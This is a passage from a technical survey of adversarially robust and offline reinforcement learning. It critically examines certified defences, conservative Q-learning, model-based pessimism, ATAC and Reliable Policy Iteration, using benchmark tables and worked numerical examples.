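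Researchers have continued to develop defences and attacks in turn. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) presents WocaR-RL, which learns a worst-case value function instead of training an attacker, and tests the method against existing attacks. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) lists newer attacks that still harm robustly trained agents. One uses perturbation directions that do not depend on the policy, and another coordinates its perturbations over time.

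### Recent benchmarks

Benchmarks have so far compared only some of these methods. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) has more than 60 tasks and can disturb observations, actions, rewards and dynamics. It tests several standard and robust algorithms and concludes that the results "highlight the deficiencies of current algorithms".

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of agents, attacks and defences on lunar-landing and highway-driving tasks. The defences filter observations before they reach an already trained policy. The table shows results for SAC, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, under an attack that repeatedly follows the policy's gradient. A score of 1 equals the agent's performance without attack or defence.

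| Defence | Lunar landing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.590 | 1.004 |
| Average of the last three observations | 0.752 | 0.530 |
| Added random noise | 0.556 | 1.003 |
| Detector that replaces suspicious observations | −0.634 | 0.170 |

Mohan and colleagues write in their abstract that temporal smoothing, the averaging method, "consistently achieves strong performance". It was the best defence in the lunar test, but on the highway it cut the agent's score almost in half, although the attack alone had not lowered it. On both tasks, the detector did far more harm than the attack. These scores probably overstate how well the defences work, because the attacks use the policy's gradient without accounting for the filter in front of it. Mohan and colleagues leave adversarial training and certified methods to future work, so their benchmark cannot be used to rank RARL, SA-PPO or ATLA.

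### Certifying an action

A certificate gives a limit that no attack of a stated size can break. The simplest kind covers a single action. Interval bounds pass a range of inputs through the network, layer by layer. If an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its weight is −2, its contribution lies between −1.2 and −0.8. Adding such ranges gives limits on every output. If the chosen action's lowest possible value is above the highest possible value of every other action, no false observation within the stated size can change the choice.

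*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews several certified methods. One of them, CARRL, chooses the action whose value has the highest guaranteed lower bound. The bound applies to the network's estimate of that value, and the estimate may be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) report certified actions for SA-DQN, their version of deep Q-learning. The attack may change each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range, about one level of brightness.

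| Game | Score without attack | Score under attack | Actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,235 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,678 | 47.5% |

If every action in a game is certified, an attack cannot change the course of the game, so the score is certified too. On Pong the certified and measured scores are both 21, so 21 is the worst-case score for the recorded games. When only 98.4% of actions are certified, this argument soon fails. If uncertified actions occur independently, only 45% of 50-step stretches contain none, and a single changed action can lead to screens that nobody has checked. On RoadRunner the attack did not lower the score, although more than half the actions were uncertified. Either the bounds are loose or the attack is weak, and we cannot tell which from these figures.

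### Certifying the return

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) derives lower bounds on the return over a fixed number of steps, although Zhang and colleagues had thought a certified reward impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks. It also introduces a new certificate for actions. Both the bounds and the certificate rely on randomised smoothing, which adds normally distributed noise to the observations. Averaging over the noise makes the result change only gradually when an attacker shifts the observation.

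For one action, they average the network's values over many noisy copies of the observation. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the network's outputs lie between 0 and 1. The choice cannot change if the attacker moves the observation by a straight-line distance of less than

(σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ],

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Values of 0.52 and 0.50 with σ = 0.1 give a radius of 0.0025. In an image of 10,000 pixels, changing every pixel by 1/255 is a distance of 0.39, more than 150 times as far. Because the averages come from samples, it also takes about 15,000 noisy copies to certify any positive radius here, with 95% confidence in each of the two estimates.

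For the return, the policy acts on a freshly noised observation at every step, and the proof treats all the noise in an episode as one long list of numbers. If the attacker can move each observation by ε over H steps, the average return falls by at most about

0.8 × (ε√H / σ) × (the range of possible returns).

With σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 80% of the range after 100 steps and more than the whole range after 157. Wu and colleagues call it potentially loose and offer two alternatives. One bounds a percentile of the return, and the other follows every action an attacker could cause at each step and takes the lowest return found. This search gives tighter limits, but two possible actions at each of 20 steps produce about a million branches.

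The long-list argument fixes the attacker's changes in advance, but a real attacker can watch the episode and react. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a bound for attackers that adapt. The key step shows that the worst such attacker does no better than one that uses its whole budget on the first observation.

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) gives a certificate of a similar form. If a noisy policy scores at least r with probability P, and returns are never negative, its average return stays at or above a target ξ for any total perturbation up to

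σ × [ Φ⁻¹(P) − Φ⁻¹(ξ/r) ].

For a policy that scores at least 400 in 95% of runs, with a target of 300, the radius is 0.97σ. At σ = 0.1, this allows a distance of 0.097 over the whole episode. The Walker2d attacks could change each of the 17 numbers in an observation by 0.05 at every step, a distance of up to 0.21 in the first step alone. To cover 500 such steps, σ would have to be nearly 5, and noise of that size would obscure the normalised observations.

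Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods on two Atari games, a driving task and cart-pole. They report that their lower bounds often came close to the scores under actual attacks. When the bound and the attack score nearly match, together they give a close estimate of the worst-case score, which neither can give alone. Li, Panda and Xiang extend return certificates to a risk-averse score that penalises variable returns. Risk-averse training generally raised the certified score, especially for larger perturbations, but too much made policies overcautious and lowered the score again.

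The smoothing proofs hold for any network and do not require a finite table, realizability or completeness. They apply only to the policy with noise added, in the environment the runs came from, so they do not cover a change in the dynamics.

### A worst case without a second learner

For some robust problems, a formula replaces the adversary. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning rewards randomness by adding the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), to the reward. The entropy is 0 if the policy always takes the same action and log 2, about 0.69, for a coin toss between two actions. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) shows that maximising reward plus entropy also maximises the worst-case return over a particular set of altered rewards.

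The set is easiest to see in a single state with two actions. The adversary may subtract Δ₁ from the reward of the first action and Δ₂ from that of the second, provided that

e^Δ₁ + e^Δ₂ ≤ 2.

For any policy, the worst-case expected reward then equals the ordinary expected reward plus the policy's entropy minus log 2. A policy can therefore lose up to 0.69 in expected reward if it always takes the same action, but nothing if it chooses between the two actions with equal probability.

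This is an exact minimum, so a half-trained adversary cannot distort it, and it holds for a neural network policy as well as a tabular one. But the designer does not choose the uncertainty set. To cut one action's reward by 0.5, the adversary must raise the other's by at least 1.05. It can never cut both, so the set excludes a uniform fall in rewards. A larger weight on the entropy bonus allows larger changes, but the adversary still cannot cut both rewards.

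The paper also covers changes in the dynamics, but that derivation uses the logarithm of the reward and counts the randomness of both the action and the next state. So the result does not apply directly to a standard algorithm trained on the original reward.

An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves a converse: for any set of possible reward functions, there is a single reward for which entropy-regularised learning gives the best worst-case policy. The converse does not need the restriction on the set, but its proof defines the single reward as log π*(a|s), where π* is the robust policy itself. Finding that reward therefore still requires robust optimisation, as the paper notes.

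## Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed dataset, without trying out actions in the environment. In this setting, SPIBB copies the behaviour policy, which collected the data, wherever data are scarce. Pessimistic methods instead let the policy choose any action, but rank actions by a deliberately low estimate of their value.

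Suppose 1,000 records of one action have an average reward of 0.6, and two records of another have an average of 0.9. An ordinary learner chooses the second action. A pessimistic learner first subtracts 1/√n from each average, where n is the number of records. The scores become 0.57 and 0.19, so it chooses the first action. The second action may still be better, in which case the pessimistic learner has chosen the worse one.

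The pessimistic correction matters more over many steps. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick the most overestimated actions, and the Bellman update then copies the error into the values of earlier states. An online agent would discover the mistake by trying the action, but an offline learner can't. A tabular learner can use visit counts to decide how much to subtract, but deep methods need another way to produce a low estimate.

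### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training loss. Their method, CQL, minimises

α × ( E_π[Q(s,a)] − E_πb[Q(s,a)] ) + ½ E[ (Q(s,a) − target)² ],

where the target is the usual Bellman target, π is the new policy, π_b is the behaviour policy, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The states come from the data. In a table, the solution is

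Q(s,a) = target − α × ( π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1 ).

Suppose the behaviour policy takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, while the new policy takes each half the time. With α = 1, CQL lowers its estimate of B's value by 4 and raises its estimate of A's by 0.44. Averaged over the new policy's choices, the estimate falls by 1.78. CQL therefore gives a low estimate of the policy's value, but it can overestimate the value of individual actions.

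Sampling error works against the penalty. The lower-bound theorem holds with high probability if in every state

α > C R_max / ( (1−γ) √N(s) D(s) ),

where N(s) is the number of visits to the state, C is a constant that depends on the confidence level, and D(s) is the average penalty at α = 1, or 1.78 in the example. With γ = 0.99, C = R_max = 1 and 100 visits, α must exceed 5.6. If the new policy moves only one percentage point of probability from A to B, α must exceed 9,000. Where the two policies agree, the penalty is zero and no α meets the condition.

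The theorem also assumes that every action occurs in every recorded state, so it does not support the claim in *A Maintenance Planning Framework using Online and Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that CQL's low values "guarantee that the learning policy prevents the execution of unseen actions".

Kumar and colleagues' safe-improvement theorem limits the shortfall below the behaviour policy to

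ζ = 2 [ C_r/(1−γ) + γ R_max C_T/(1−γ)² ] × E[ √( |A| (D(s)+1) / N(s) ) ] − G,

where C_r and C_T are constants for the errors in rewards and transitions, and G is the gain predicted by the model estimated from the data. The policy maximises its estimated return minus the penalty. Since the behaviour policy has no penalty, G must be at least as large as the new policy's own penalty.

With γ = 0.99, four actions, 10,000 visits to every state and all the constants set to 1, the first term is at least 400, although returns must lie between −100 and 100. The term is 400 even if CQL returns the behaviour policy unchanged, because the proof bounds the estimation errors of the learned and behaviour policies separately. Like SPIBB's theorem, this one applies to finite tables with enough visits to each state.

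### CQL with features and networks

A small example contradicts the linear-feature version of the lower-bound theorem. One state has two actions, worth 1 and 0.5, which appear equally often in the data. A model with a single parameter w estimates their values as w and 0.5w, so w = 1 is exactly right. If the policy being evaluated always takes the second action, the penalty is α(0.5w − 0.75w), which gets smaller as w grows, so training raises w to 1 + 0.4α. The policy's estimated value is then 0.5 + 0.2α, which is too high for every positive α. Adding a constant feature fixes this example, but the theorem does not require one.

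Kumar and colleagues also say that any positive α is enough if the linear class can represent the true value function, but their formula requires the class to represent the Bellman update of the current estimate, which is closer to completeness than to realizability. Another version of the theorem covers networks that behave almost like linear models during training and take one gradient step per update. They leave "a rigorous theoretical analysis of CQL with deep neural nets" to future work.

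The deep implementation replaces the new policy's average value with log Σ exp Q(s,a), a smooth version of the maximum. On control tasks, it adjusts α automatically during training instead of computing it from the theorem. Kumar and colleagues tested whether the values were still low by comparing the average predicted value with the actual discounted return on three datasets for the Hopper robot. Positive numbers in the table mean overestimation. The ensemble takes the lowest prediction of 20 networks, and BEAR keeps the policy close to the data.

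| Dataset | CQL | CQL without the π_b term | Ensemble of 20 | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 24,050 | 66 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 885,000 | 4 |

CQL was the only approach with consistently low estimates, and the π_b term made them much less extreme. This is good evidence that the penalty works on average, but not that the estimates are low in every state. All three datasets also come from the same robot.

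CQL also performed well on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets scored so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. On a mixture of medium and expert data for Walker2d, CQL scored 98.7, while a network trained to imitate the data scored 11.3. But on a dataset for spinning a pen with a robotic hand, CQL scored 39.2 and imitation 56.9, which one would not expect if CQL reliably improved on its data.

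Later work has the same gap between theorem and experiment. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Policy Improvement Operators*, shift each action along the gradient of estimated value with respect to the action, which exists only for continuous actions. Their main safe-improvement theorem, however, assumes discrete states and actions, and its bound divides by the square root of each state-action pair's visit count. They state in a footnote that the discreteness is only for the analysis and refer to an appendix for more general cases. The experiments use simulated robots with continuous states and actions.

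### Penalising an uncertain model

A different approach trains a model of the environment on the data and then lets the agent practise in the model. The danger is that the agent will exploit the model's mistakes. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from an exact expression for the error:

J_model(π) − J(π) = γ × the discounted sum of E_model[ V^π(s′) ] − E_true[ V^π(s′) ],

where the sum follows the visits of π in the learned model, and V^π is the policy's true value function. The program can simulate these visits, which avoids the main difficulty with the performance difference lemma. It still doesn't know V^π or the true transition probabilities.

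MOPO therefore assumes an error estimate u(s,a) that is never smaller than the model's true error, measured by summing the absolute differences in next-state probabilities. This must hold for every state-action pair, including those far from the data. The agent then trains with the reward

r(s,a) − λ u(s,a), where λ = γ r_max / (1−γ)

and r_max is the largest absolute reward. Its return in the model is now a lower bound on its real return. If the agent finds the best policy for this reward, that policy's real return is at least

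J(π) − 2λ U(π)

for any other policy π, where U(π) is the discounted sum of u over the visits of π in the model. Taking π to be the behaviour policy gives a safety guarantee.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, λ is 99. If u is 0.01 everywhere, U is 1 and the policy's return may fall 198 short, when possible returns span a range of 200. To limit the shortfall to 10, u would have to be about 0.0005.

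The assumption is an even bigger problem for the simulated robots in MOPO's main experiments. The simulator computes a single next state, while MOPO's network predicts a normal distribution. The summed difference between a single point and any continuous distribution is always 2, the maximum, however accurate the prediction. The theorem can also use a distance between next states, but that requires knowing how quickly the true value function can change from one state to another. Yu and colleagues call this assumption "generally impossible to verify".

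The implementation trains several networks that each predict an average next state and a spread around it. It uses the largest predicted spread as u, and the user picks λ by hand. The paper states that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". The predicted spread can be much smaller than the actual error. If every network predicts a position of 5 with a spread of 0.1 and the robot ends up at 8, the penalty reflects only the 0.1, though the prediction was off by 3.

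MOPO had the highest average score on all three of D4RL's mixed datasets. On Hopper's medium-expert data, however, it scored 23.7, while imitation scored 111.9 and MOPO without its penalty scored 56.0. Yu and colleagues had inferred from their theorem that MOPO should do at least as well as the behaviour policy. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still credits MOPO with "theoretical guarantees on behavior policy improvement", without mentioning the missing error estimate. It also describes the related methods MOReL, which ends a simulated run when its models disagree strongly, and COMBO, which builds on MOPO and adds further improvement guarantees.

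### Failure with a perfect model

If model error limits these methods, a better model should help. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator. Every penalty for model error is then zero, so MOPO, MOBILE (the strongest such method at the time) and similar methods all become the same algorithm. The paper also proposes its own method, RAVL.

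| Robot and dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
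| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

Existing methods clearly collapse on Walker2d, though the abstract's statement that they "completely fail" is too strong for HalfCheetah. MOPO's theorem predicts the opposite of a collapse, because with zero error the learned policy should be optimal.

The theorem holds, but it assumes the agent finds the best policy for full-length runs in the model. The code starts each simulated run at a recorded state and stops it after a few steps, to keep model errors from building up. Some states can then be reached only on the last step of a run, and Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. Training uses the estimated values of these states as targets for earlier states, but never corrects those values.

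Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example shows how value estimates can diverge. The estimates are w for "start" and 2w for "end". If end is an edge-of-reach state, training fits only the value of start to its target, 2γw. At γ = 0.95, each update multiplies w by 1.9, so a w that starts at 1 passes 100 million after 29 updates, although the model is perfect and all rewards are zero.

The measurements fit this explanation. For model error to explain the exploding values on Walker2d, the simulated rewards would have had to be around 100 million, but they stayed below 10. In a simple two-dimensional task, correcting the values at 0.4% of the states sampled in training prevented the failure completely. RAVL trains many value networks and uses their lowest prediction as the target, which gives low values to states where the networks disagree.

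So the older penalties seem to have worked mainly because they also penalized edge-of-reach states, which their theory does not account for. These states tend to be far from the data, where a model is usually least certain. Sims and colleagues found that the model-error penalties were correlated with disagreement among the value networks. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence for the theorem that motivated the method. Sims and colleagues add that learned models are unusually accurate on these benchmarks, and that model error may matter more elsewhere.

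### What no algorithm can do

In *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) construct a problem in which every policy's value function is linear in d known features and the data cover all the features as evenly as possible. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples proportional to (d/2)^H just to estimate the value of one policy, where H is the number of steps.

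For d = 20, their problem works like this:

1. At each of the H steps there are ten ordinary states and one special state. The data contain both actions in all the ordinary states, but no actions in the special ones.
2. One action leads to the next special state. The other leads from an ordinary state to the corresponding ordinary state at the next step.
3. The features force the value of a special state to be √10 times the average value of the ordinary states at the same step, when the agent takes the first action there.
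4. At the last step, the ordinary states pay +1 or −1. The average payment is either exactly zero or 10^(−H/2).

Step 3 multiplies the value by √10 at each of the H steps, so the first special state has a value of either 0 or 1. For H = 10, distinguishing the two cases requires detecting an average reward of 0.00001 among rewards of ±1, which takes on the order of ten billion samples, even though the problem has only 110 states. If H were 1, as in ordinary supervised learning, the same features and coverage would give accurate estimates from a modest amount of data.

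A pessimistic algorithm can still report a safe lower bound of zero here, but it cannot determine whether the policy is worth 1. Wang and colleagues show that this difficulty disappears if completeness holds or if the data are close to what the policy itself would generate. In the second case, their error bound contains a product of mismatch factors, one for each step. A factor of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a product of about 13,800.

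In *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues give a construction in which the difficulty comes from extra data about states that no policy can reach. The special states are missing from the data, but poor coverage is not the cause, because the result assumes concentrability, a limit on the coverage ratio that holds for every policy.

The agent makes one decision. The first action has a known value of 3/8, leaving out a common factor. The second leads to a random state from a hidden group, and its value is either 1/4 or 1/2. The data, however, cover a much larger set of states evenly, in one of two ways:

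| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of states in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a hidden-group state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that any other state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Overall share of transitions to X, Z and Y | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 |
| Value of the second action | 1/4 | 1/2 |

X gives a reward of 1 and Y gives 0. The reward at Z differs between the cases, but it is not in the data because no policy can reach Z. The overall shares are identical, so the cases look different only if the same intermediate state appears more than once. With S states, any algorithm needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) samples, even though the function class contains just two functions. For a problem with as many states as Tetris, that is about 10^20 samples.

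A second theorem covers data that a policy, or a mixture of policies, could have collected. The number of samples required then grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the concentrability coefficient or the planning horizon. This requirement is a weaker obstacle when the coefficient is moderate, since the exponential term is only 4 at a coefficient of 64 but reaches a million at 640.

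Both theorems treat the data as separate transitions, whereas real records usually contain whole trajectories. Whether trajectories help depends on the function class. A different paper with the same main title, *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia et al., 2024), proves that they do not help in the worst case, assuming only realizability and concentrability. The proof converts a hard problem with separate transitions into one in which whole trajectories reveal nothing useful.

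Tkachuk and Weisz (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, make a stronger assumption, that the action values of every policy are linear in known features. They prove that with concentrability and whole trajectories, the number of samples needed does not depend on the number of states. Their proof approximates the problem by one with linear transitions, which requires skipping certain states. Trajectories make this easy because they record what happened after the skipped states. Nobody has yet shown that the computation can be done efficiently.

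### Values that fit the data

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-Consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee for general function classes by assuming completeness as well as realizability. For each policy, they keep every value function in the class that roughly satisfies the policy's Bellman equation on the data. The policy's score is the lowest value that any of these functions gives the starting state, and they choose the policy with the highest score. The true value function is very likely to be among those kept, so the score is very likely a lower bound on the policy's return.

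This approach needs neither visit counts nor a separate penalty for each action. The data need to cover only the policy one wants to compete with. The possible loss relative to that policy grows with the square root of the coverage ratio and shrinks as 1/√n with the number of transitions n. Policies that the data cover poorly do no harm, because some function that fits the data will give them a low value.

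Completeness matters because single transitions give a biased estimate of the squared Bellman error, the same problem that arose in DualDICE. If the next state is worth 0 or 2 with equal probability, even the correct prediction, 1, always has a squared error of 1. Xie and colleagues subtract the smallest squared error of any function in the class against the same targets. This removes the noise only if the class contains a function close to the true Bellman update.

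Searching all the functions that fit the data is impractical for a neural network, so the paper also gives a version that replaces the search with a penalty. This version still scores each policy by its absolute value, but a badly chosen penalty weight can make it select a policy worse than the one that collected the data.

### A floor at the behaviour policy

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, fix this by scoring each policy relative to the behaviour policy. Their algorithm, ATAC, is a game between an actor, which chooses a policy π from a class Π, and a critic, which chooses a value function f from a class F:

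actor: maximise L(π, f^π) over π in Π,

critic: f^π minimises L(π, f) + β B(π, f) over f in F.

Here L(π,f) = E[ f(s,π) − f(s,a) ] is the apparent advantage of the new policy's actions over the recorded ones, where f(s,π) is the average of f over the actions of π. B(π,f) is the average squared Bellman error. The critic therefore favours value functions that assign low values to π's actions relative to the recorded ones, while β sets the penalty for value functions that do not fit the data.

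If F contains the true action values Q^π of every policy in Π, and Π contains the behaviour policy π_b, the result cannot be worse than π_b. With unlimited data, the proof is short:

1. The performance difference lemma with the two policies swapped gives (1−γ)(J(π) − J(π_b)) = L(π, Q^π). The states in this formula are those that π_b visits, which are the ones in the data.
2. Q^π has no Bellman error, so choosing it would give the critic a total of L(π, Q^π). The critic's best choice has a total no higher than this.
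3. The term βB cannot be negative, so L(π, f^π) is also no higher than L(π, Q^π). The actor's score is therefore a lower bound on (1−γ) times the true improvement.
4. The behaviour policy scores exactly zero, whatever the critic chooses. The policy with the highest score therefore scores at least zero, and its true improvement is at least zero.

This holds for every β ≥ 0 and doesn't require a finite state space, completeness, or data about what other policies would do. It doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the actor doesn't have to find the best policy or estimate a return accurately.

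The weight β still determines how much the policy improves. Suppose that in a one-step problem the behaviour policy takes action A, worth 0.5, 90% of the time and action B, worth 0.8, 10% of the time. ATAC moves 2.7 percentage points of probability to B when β is 1, 27 points when β is 10, and all 90 when β is 100. The policy's true value rises by 0.008, 0.081 and 0.27 respectively. When β is 0, the only safe choice is to imitate the data.

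In one-step problems like this, ATAC's critic minimises the same loss as CQL with α = 1/(2β). Measuring values relative to the behaviour policy also resolves the counterexample to CQL's linear theorem. There, the penalty raised the new policy's estimated value from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.2α, but raised the behaviour policy's more, from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.3α. The estimated difference is −0.25 − 0.1α, which is below the true difference of −0.25, as the proof requires.

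### What remains with finite data and networks

With finite data, the policy can fall slightly below the behaviour policy. Up to constants, Cheng and colleagues' bound on the shortfall has the form

[ V_max √(c/n) + β V_max² c/n ] / (1−γ),

where c is the logarithm of the number of combinations of a policy and a value function, divided by δ. The first term is the sampling error in L. The second arises because even the true values appear to have a small Bellman error in a finite sample, which β multiplies. Both terms vanish with more data as long as β grows more slowly than n. To compete with the best policy that the data cover, Cheng and colleagues set β in proportion to n^(2/3), which is within this range, but that result also needs completeness.

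The number of states does not appear in the bound, but the bound is still large. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, a million transitions and c = 10, the first term is about 32 out of a possible 100, and the second is 10β. If δ = 0.05, setting c = 10 allows only about 1,100 combinations, far fewer than any neural network can represent.

Further errors arise when the assumptions hold only approximately. If F contains only an approximation to Q^π, the actor's score can exceed the true improvement by the approximation error plus β times the approximation's squared Bellman error, so a large β makes a poor function class more dangerous. If Π does not contain the behaviour policy, the floor drops to the best score Π allows. This can easily happen with human demonstrations, since people act on memories and observations that the recorded state leaves out. An actor that has not finished optimising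 adds another error.

The neural implementation differs from the algorithm analyzed in the proof. As with O3SRL, the theorem covers a policy drawn at random from those produced in training, whereas the code keeps the last one. The code trains two critics against slowly updated copies of themselves instead of subtracting the smallest achievable Bellman error. It also updates the actor much more slowly than the critics, to approximate a critic fully optimized against each new policy, and it starts by training the actor to imitate the data.

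The code also samples recorded steps uniformly, although the lemma requires discounted visits. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run should have 63% of the weight, but uniform sampling gives them 10%. A policy could therefore look better than the behaviour policy because of gains late in the run, yet have a lower discounted return.

ATAC outperformed earlier methods on a range of D4RL control tasks despite its departures from the theory. But nobody has shown that its networks can represent the action values of every policy the actor might try, and a low training error would not prove it.

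*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) replaces CQL's one-step update with one that follows recorded trajectories for several steps. This moves the estimates towards the behaviour policy's values and makes them less pessimistic. The abstract claims performance at least equal to the behaviour policy's, along with near-optimality guarantees, "a milestone that previous conservative approaches could not achieve". However, ATAC had already combined these two kinds of guarantee in 2022, under its assumptions about the function class.

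## Two guarantees rebuilt for function approximation

ATAC's protection against falling below the behaviour policy does not require a table, but it applies to learning from a fixed dataset. An agent that keeps evaluating and improving its own policy has a weaker classical guarantee, the error bound for approximate policy iteration. If no estimated value is ever off by more than ε, the policy's loss compared with the best policy eventually falls to at most

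2γε / (1−γ)².

In each round, acting greedily on values with error up to ε can lose up to 2γε/(1−γ), by Kakade and Langford's one-step bound. Each round also shrinks the previous gap to the best policy by a factor of γ, so the gap settles at no more than 1/(1−γ) times the one-round loss, or 2γε/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.95, a value error of 0.1 allows a gap of 76. With rewards between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 20, so the bound is vacuous for any error above 0.026. Even with smaller errors, the policy may keep alternating between getting better and getting worse.

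In 2025, two groups of researchers tried to recover the stronger tabular guarantee that updates do no harm. One changed how the agent estimates values, and the other limited how much the policy may change while the agent learns a model of its environment.

### Estimates that stay below the truth

*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) introduces Reliable Policy Iteration (RPI). RPI looks for a function in the class that is guaranteed not to exceed the current policy's action values, whereas most methods look for the function closest to those values.

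Write T_π f for the Bellman update of a function f under the policy π. Given the last estimate f_k, RPI picks the function in the class that is farthest from f_k among those that satisfy

T_π f ≥ f ≥ f_k

at every state-action pair. The left-hand inequality makes f a lower bound on the policy's true values:

1. Raising the values in a function never lowers its Bellman update. Applying the update to both sides of T_π f ≥ f therefore gives T_π(T_π f) ≥ T_π f ≥ f.
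2. After any number of further updates, the result is still at least f.
3. Repeated updates converge to the true action values Q^π, so Q^π ≥ f.

RPI moves as far as possible from the last estimate, f_k, because every permitted function lies between f_k and the true value function, Q^π. If distance is a weighted sum of absolute differences, the permitted function farthest from f_k is therefore also the one nearest to Q^π. In the tabular case, that function is Q^π itself, and RPI becomes ordinary policy iteration.

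The policy then switches to the actions with the highest estimates. This can only raise the Bellman update of f, so f is also a lower bound on the new policy's value, and the next evaluation can start from it. The lower bounds therefore never decrease from one iteration to the next. The argument requires neither realizability nor completeness, so the bounds remain valid even when a poor function class makes them loose.

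RPI also cannot diverge the way ordinary value fitting does. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example, both states have a true value of zero, and the program assigns them the values w and 2w. At γ = 0.95, the inequalities require 1.9w ≥ w and 1.9w ≥ 2w, and only w = 0, the correct answer, satisfies both.

### What the floor leaves open

Eshwar and colleagues write that RPI "fully restores the classical PI [policy iteration] guarantees". This claim is too strong, because only the estimates are guaranteed never to fall. The policy itself can get worse, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.

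A one-step task shows this. Action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 0.5. The function class has one parameter, w, and assigns the value w to A and w + 0.2 to B. Because the task ends after one step, the Bellman update of any function is just the reward, so the inequalities require w ≤ 1 and w + 0.2 ≤ 0.5. The agent starts with w = 0 and a policy that takes A. RPI raises w to 0.3. The estimates are then 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, so the policy switches to B. The guaranteed return has risen from 0 to 0.5, but the actual return has fallen from 1 to 0.5. Since w can't rise further, the agent keeps taking B.

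The proof also requires the inequality to hold at every state-action pair, including those the policy never visits. In an example from the paper, with γ = 0.9, an agent can stay where it is, with a reward of −1 per step, or jump, with a reward of −2, into a trap where the reward is −10 per step. Staying has a value of −10 and jumping has a value of −92. The function class assigns the value p to staying and 2p + 15 to both jumping and the trap, where p is a parameter.

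Ordinary evaluation fits only the visited pairs and sets p = −10. This makes jumping look worth −5, so the agent jumps and its return drops to −92. RPI avoids this mistake and keeps the best policy, worth −10, but guarantees only −57.5. The guarantee is low entirely because of the trap, a state the agent never enters. The trap is worth −100, so 2p + 15 can be no higher than −100, and p can be no higher than −57.5.

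Eshwar and colleagues also bound the final policy's loss by the largest remaining difference between T_π f and f, divided by 1 − γ. This bound has one fewer factor of 1/(1−γ) than the classical bound, and anyone who knows the model can compute it. In the trap example, the bound is 80, although the actual loss is zero.

Another requirement is a valid starting function. In the two-state example, the only valid start is the correct answer. If the function class lets the program add a constant to all values, a valid start always exists, because lowering every value by c raises T_π f − f by (1−γ)c everywhere. Fixing a violation of 2 at γ = 0.95 requires lowering every value by 40, so the first floor may be very low.

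The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a known model. The three-line argument would also work for bounded functions on a continuous space, but a program could not check infinitely many inequalities one by one. The paper's inventory problem has 50 stock levels and 50 order sizes, so there are 2,500 pairs to check for a function with 75 parameters.

RPI had the best average return over 100 runs on this problem. Conservative policy iteration estimated the true values more accurately but produced worse policies. RPI also did best on a chain of 50 states. That test is less informative because it used 90 features for 100 state-action pairs, which is nearly a table, and the paper gives results only for the best of ten random feature sets.

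### Small steps above the floor

A conservative variant, CRPI, keeps the evaluation step but mixes only a share α of the greedy policy into the old one, as Kakade and Langford did. For the new policy π′, the paper proves that

J(π′) − F ≥ αγA/(1−γ) − α²γ²DS/(2(1−γ)²) + G.

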